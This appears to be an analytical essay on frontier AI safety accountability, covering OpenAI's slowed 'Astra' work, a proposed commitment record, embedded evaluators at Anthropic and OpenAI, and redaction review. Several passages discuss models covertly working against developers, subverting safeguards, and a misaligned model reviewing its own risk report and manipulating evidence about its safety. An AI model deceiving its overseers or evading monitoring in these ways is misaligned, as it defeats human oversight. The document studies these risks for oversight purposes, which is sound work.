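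In August 2026, OpenAI said it would "slow down" work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that many Astra workloads were still paused, while some training and testing already met its new security requirements. OpenAI later disclosed that on 28 August it had restarted a large training run it had held back.

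OpenAI slowed down rather than halting, so on a strict reading it may have broken its rule. But the rule requires a halt only until the company has specified the standard, which it may have done almost immediately because it was already tightening security after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could also argue that the rule didn't apply until September, when it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. That argument would fit badly with its practice of treating a model as having reached the threshold when it can't rule that out.

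A copy of OpenAI's Critical standard, and the date OpenAI specified it, would settle most of this. Larkfield could provide the same information in two lines of its record.

OpenAI has shown it can write this kind of entry, with a trigger, an owner and a deadline. If its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an alert. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In November the company published further safeguards for research, internal use and external use. They include a mechanism that stops a model's output during research within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

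Responsibility for the larger decision is also fairly clear. Samadi (2026) notes in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk.

A permanent identifier will soon matter for the halt rule too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. If the new version moves, splits or removes the halt rule, readers will need a way to find out what happened to it.

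### Two tests of whether the records work

One simple measure is the share of a company's commitments that have every link in the chain, from risk to revision. This is much stricter than an average. Suppose Larkfield has 50 commitments, and each of the six links is present for 90% of them. If the gaps are independent of each other, only about half the commitments have a complete chain:

*0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53*

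Larkfield could truthfully advertise that 90% of its links were in place, even though an outsider could not fully trace 23 or 24 of its 50 commitments.

Reviewers would have to decide how to count partial entries. OpenAI's cyber commitment fails if every link must be fully public but passes if partial entries count, so it would be best to publish results under both rules. Reviewers should also draw up the list of commitments themselves, so that a company can't raise its score by deleting promises with poor records. A company could also raise its score by never making promises about a risk it finds hard to document, and listing the risks that have no commitment would expose this.

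The other test is whether two outsiders, working separately, reconstruct the same chain. Each would write down the rule, evidence, verdict and action, with the passage that supports each, and a third person would compare the results.

This could have caught the ambiguous rule behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because one reader might have found one condition in it while the other found two. OpenAI could then have fixed the sentence before anything depended on it.

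Simple agreement rates can flatter a record, because two people will often agree by chance. Suppose two reviewers check 100 links, each marks 80 as present, and they agree on 86. If they had assigned those marks at random, they would still have agreed on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*(0.86 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.56*

The reviewers' agreement was only a little over halfway between chance and perfect, which is much less impressive than 86%. Having other people check finished scores, as SaferAI did, catches mistakes. But people who have seen a score may be drawn toward it, so the reviewers here should not see each other's work until both have finished.

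A company could pass both tests and still have a safeguard that doesn't work. Anthropic, for example, might have passed them while its biological-weapons filters were off on some platforms.

### The same record for a government strategy

A government could use almost the same record. The owner would be a specific agency with the money and legal power to act, and the verdicts would cover progress on each action instead of each model's abilities. For the June 2026 order's 30-day period of early access to powerful models, the record would describe the kind of cyberattack the government fears and explain why testers need 30 days instead of the 90 in earlier drafts. It would list the director of the National Security Agency as the person who decides which models count, and mark the classified threshold as redacted. It might be sensible to let the 30-day period lapse if testing the first few models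 took longer than a month. The government could publish nearly all of this without revealing any tests.

### Objections to a standard

AI changes much faster than formal standards. Ziosi and colleagues note that the International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic issued four versions of its policy in four months of 2026. A standard that prescribed particular tests would soon become outdated. OpenAI, for example, has already retired the two tests it used to assess High cyber abilities, because its models had saturated them.

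The record avoids most of this problem because it keeps the questions fixed and lets companies change their answers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for a similar approach to public policy, agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening the rules as capabilities evolve.

Even the standard's questions contain assumptions. A field for thresholds could push a company to adopt a number it thinks is meaningless. Anthropic now relies more on general arguments about risk, so it should be able to enter the claim it is defending and the findings that would refute that claim.

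The legal objection is harder to answer. Under SB 53, Larkfield could break the law by missing any deadline it adds. A detailed record would also help anyone suing the company.

One remedy is for the law to enforce a company's promises without penalizing honest mistakes in its estimates. If Larkfield honestly estimates 20 attempted attacks a year and the true number is 200, it shouldn't be penalized for the mistake. It should be penalized if it learned the true number and didn't update its record. This would extend SB 53's existing exception for statements made in good faith. The law would also have to require an entry in every field, so that readers could at least see where a company was being vague. Without both changes, company lawyers will probably advise leaving the deadlines out.

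Filling in forms can also take the place of safety work. Samadi warns that a company could mention all eight of the audit's categories without producing any better evidence. Some of the many entries in the Nimrod safety case described equipment that the aircraft didn't have. Short records help because front-line staff might read them. It helps even more if each entry refers to something outside the record, such as a traffic log or a signed decision, and someone regularly compares a sample of entries with the real system. That person will often need access to confidential material, so public records alone aren't enough.

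Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and a few dozen short records would cost almost nothing by comparison. Cost could matter more for a small developer, which has fewer staff and may need a lawyer to check each entry.

For that developer, though, the evidence would be the expensive part. The laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices cost $1.9 million, and no standard should require every company to repeat it. A small company could cite the published trial and explain how its own model differs, or write "none". An industry body or government agency could also publish threat models for everyone to reuse.

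A standard could start with SB 53's exemption for smaller developers, but a developer's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. If a small developer's model reaches a level at which larger companies add safeguards, the developer should have to complete the full record for that risk.

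## Who can check the parts that cannot be published?

Readers can tell from a redaction marker that something is missing, but not whether it would change their minds. To find that out, they need someone they trust to see the full record and report back. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, on quite different terms.

### Why some links stay closed

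Anthropic's policy gives four main grounds for redacting a risk report: public safety, intellectual property, privacy and legal obligations. Weapons are the clearest case, because detailed evidence about weapons risks could help an attacker. A full description of a company's monitoring would help people avoid it, and conversations with contractors may contain personal information. A summary is often enough in these cases. Someone reading about a laboratory trial, for example, mostly needs to know how many people succeeded, not what they did at each step.

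Trade secrets are harder to summarize because they can be the evidence. To judge whether AI is speeding up a company's research, a reader would want to know how much computing power the company uses and how its training methods have improved, which rivals would also want to know. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company can't share. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a person who knew about the labs' past dealings with evaluators described this overlap and said it can lead to arguments and redactions.

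### What a checker's approval is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that Larkfield's unpublished evidence supports its verdict. A reviewer then reads the evidence and approves it. If this reviewer approves sound evidence 95% of the time and unsound evidence 20% of the time, the reader should now be 95% confident:

*(0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.95*

But if the reviewer depends on Larkfield and would approve unsound evidence 80% of the time, the same approval raises the reader's confidence only to about 83%. An honest reviewer who sees too little to notice most problems is no more useful. Readers therefore need to know who chose the reviewer, what the reviewer saw and who could remove findings before publication.

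### Four arrangements compared

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams, according to the Ukrainian news story *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic compared the researchers to the examiners regulators station inside large banks.

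In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Transluce is a nonprofit that investigates model behavior, and Goodfire analyzes what happens inside models.

The table compares these arrangements with two others, the external reviews described in Anthropic's policy and the reports that companies send to regulators.

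| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | What the checker sees | Who can redact or delay | What the checker judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but has no veto | Substance: risks, incidents and practices |
| Assessors inside OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, tests and records | OpenAI can seek redactions and delays | Substance, within an agreed scope |
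| External review of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic, with approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust | The report, with only legally necessary redactions | Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish freely | Substance, including the redactions |
| Reports to regulators | The law | In the EU, the full framework and model reports; in California, summaries and incident reports | In the EU, companies can redact only where national security law requires it; in California, they write the summaries | In the EU, mostly substance; in California, mostly whether companies followed their frameworks and told the truth |

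**METR inside Anthropic.** Anthropic can redact information including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted content. These terms are fairly close to the promise Anthropic's chief executive made in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". Two days before Anthropic announced the terms, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

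But METR's first big report after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out under broader redaction rights. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Narrower redaction categories might not have kept all of that evidence in the report, since some details that would help a rival are also details about architecture.

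Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI as assessors for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI was due to start in early December. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves each staff member and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

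The most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will test at least one. Transluce's full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee could learn of a danger that the public never hears about. California's law has the same gap, since companies' summaries of the risks from internal use are confidential.

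Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It can at least say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

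A short pilot is a reasonable way to start, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027. But the pilot is far from what GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends, which is continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. GovAI would first assess how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned.

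**External review of risk reports** gives outside reviewers the most freedom, at least on paper. They receive a nearly complete report within a week of Anthropic's board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can also criticize Anthropic's conduct during the review.

The weakness of full reviews is that Anthropic rarely has to hold one. The policy requires a full review only if a model is past the automated-research threshold and redactions stop readers from meaningfully assessing the report's conclusions. The Trust can also request a review, though it had not done so as of August, and that review may be private.

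Anthropic also decides for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early warning threshold. If they had, and Anthropic wrongly decided otherwise, one of the conditions for a compulsory review of that decision would also have gone unmet. The Trust should probably request a review whenever the company says that a model is close to the threshold.

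Anthropic also commissions a separate review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That reviewer could confirm that a risk report came out on time, but wouldn't judge whether the report's ratings were right.

**Regulators.** Companies can't choose their regulators or ask them to leave, so regulators are more independent than any of the evaluators above. But a regulator needs staff who can recognize a bad argument about AI. Ziosi says California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Regulators also don't routinely publish their reasoning about each model, so even after a thorough check, outsiders may learn little more than that the regulator imposed no penalty.

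### Is a checker independent if the company lets it in?

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, but Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has also brought in, is paid. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

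Reviewers can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is not one because it has too few staff, close social links to the company and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those people. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest.

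Anthropic's policy has a similar rule for its formal external reviewers. It excludes organizations with a financial interest in Anthropic, and individuals who live with, or have family or romantic ties to, anyone there. It doesn't exclude friends or people who share a workplace.

Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank examiner's authority, since Anthropic could end METR's access after a critical report and a bank can't do that to its examiner. But Gyges goes too far in treating METR as no real check, because METR has repeatedly published conclusions less favorable than Anthropic's own. The arrangement would face a harder test if METR found a serious danger just before a valuable release, because Anthropic would then have much more to lose.

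AI companies fear that embedded evaluators will take secrets to a rival. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. The ban on working at two labs seems easier to justify, because employees may be less candid with an evaluator if a colleague is watching.

### How to judge a redaction without revealing it

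Anthropic's policy asks external reviewers four questions about its redactions:

- **Scope:** what kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- **Justification:** does the reviewer agree with the public reasons for removing it?
- **Balance:** did Anthropic weigh its own interests fairly against the public's interest in knowing?
- **Materiality:** does the missing information affect any of the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report?

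A reviewer can answer all four questions without disclosing any of the hidden text, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version of its risk report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the passages removed to protect intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. It thought the label on the safety passage should also have mentioned operational security.

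METR thought that publishing any of the five hidden passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside. The hidden material had little influence on METR's conclusions. A reader who trusts METR therefore has little reason to worry about the gaps.

In the November assessment, METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden. In such cases, this method lets readers learn whether the redacted material matters, but very little about what it covers.

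The four questions also cover only what a company wrote down and then removed. For the sabotage review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions privately, and METR didn't assess whether each answer should have been in the report. In one answer, Anthropic said that a scan for bad incentives in the model's training had failed to run on 4% of the training environments. Anthropic had done a basic human check of those environments, which substantially reassured METR. Someone who had only the risk report would not have known to ask about the failure.

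A public sentence can also sound more certain than the private evidence behind it. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a consultant's article (Brinsa, 2026), reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, because Anthropic also said privately that its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but readers could not tell how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold of two.

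### Anthropic's own model as a reviewer

Anthropic had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 check the August report against the company's internal records and also asked it whether the draft redacted too much. The model made three criticisms, according to The Next Web.

Claude's broadest complaint was that one section was too reassuring. The second was that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. The third concerned the incident that Anthropic had redacted in full, which Claude considered among the most informative about whether the models were aligned. Claude wrote that "the public record is poorer for its absence" and argued for including an abstracted version.

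Claude also disclosed that senior people at Anthropic had disagreed about whether to raise the misalignment risk rating from very low to low. Anthropic said the first two criticisms would have been worth addressing in more detail given more time, but it published the report anyway.

Claude acknowledged its conflict of interest at the start, but the conflict goes beyond ordinary loyalty to an employer. Anthropic trained Claude and chose what it could search, and the section Claude reviewed was about whether models like it might deceive Anthropic. A misaligned model would have a strong incentive to call that section sound.

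That makes Claude's praise weak evidence, like approval from the dependent reviewer in Larkfield's example. Claude's criticisms deserve more weight because they are specific and Anthropic accepted them as fair. Anthropic warns in its policy that as AI systems become more capable, developers should consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. A model can usefully search millions of messages for omissions, but a person outside the company should check what it finds. METR would be well placed to judge the redacted incident, since its October terms let it say whether a redaction is justified.

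### What should an auditor check against?

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, wants outsiders to know how thorough an audit was. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues at AVERI and elsewhere proposed four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At the highest, auditors would check a company continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tried to deceive them.

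Such a scale would make the phrase "independently audited" more informative. In Larkfield's example, a higher level should mean a lower chance that unsound evidence gets approved. Transluce's six-week pilot looks closest to the bottom of the scale. METR's access at Anthropic goes further, but it still depends heavily on the company's cooperation.

Gallagher objects that a rigorous audit proves little if the commitment is weak. She thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework, because in her view Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with. Similarly, Larkfield's rival promised only to "apply mitigations as appropriate", so even an auditor with complete access could confirm only that the rival had kept its promise, not that the promise was adequate.

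Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial solution in which evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. One claim Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. That claim could turn out to be false, unlike a promise to act "as appropriate". But somebody still has to decide which claims a company must make and how much evidence is enough.

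In American accounting, as Gallagher explains, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an independent nonprofit with technical expertise, writes the rules, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the board. Auditors then check each company's accounts against those rules, which the company didn't write.

Gallagher also describes a proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A government would set the outcomes it wants, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways to achieve them. Competition could encourage better methods, but AI companies might prefer the most lenient body, so the government would have to be willing to revoke licenses.

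Gallagher agrees with the policy analyst Dean Ball that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical rules, but doesn't think the companies should either. Anthropic's own policy similarly says that, in the long run, third parties should ideally determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough.

The accounting comparison is imperfect because accountants know far better how to count money than anyone knows how to measure the risk from an AI model. But accounting rules govern how a company calculates and reports its profit, not how much profit it should make. An AI standards board could begin the same way, by defining how companies must state their risk tolerance and estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. Larkfield could still choose a limit of five expected deaths a year, but it would have to estimate them by the same rules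 as its rivals.
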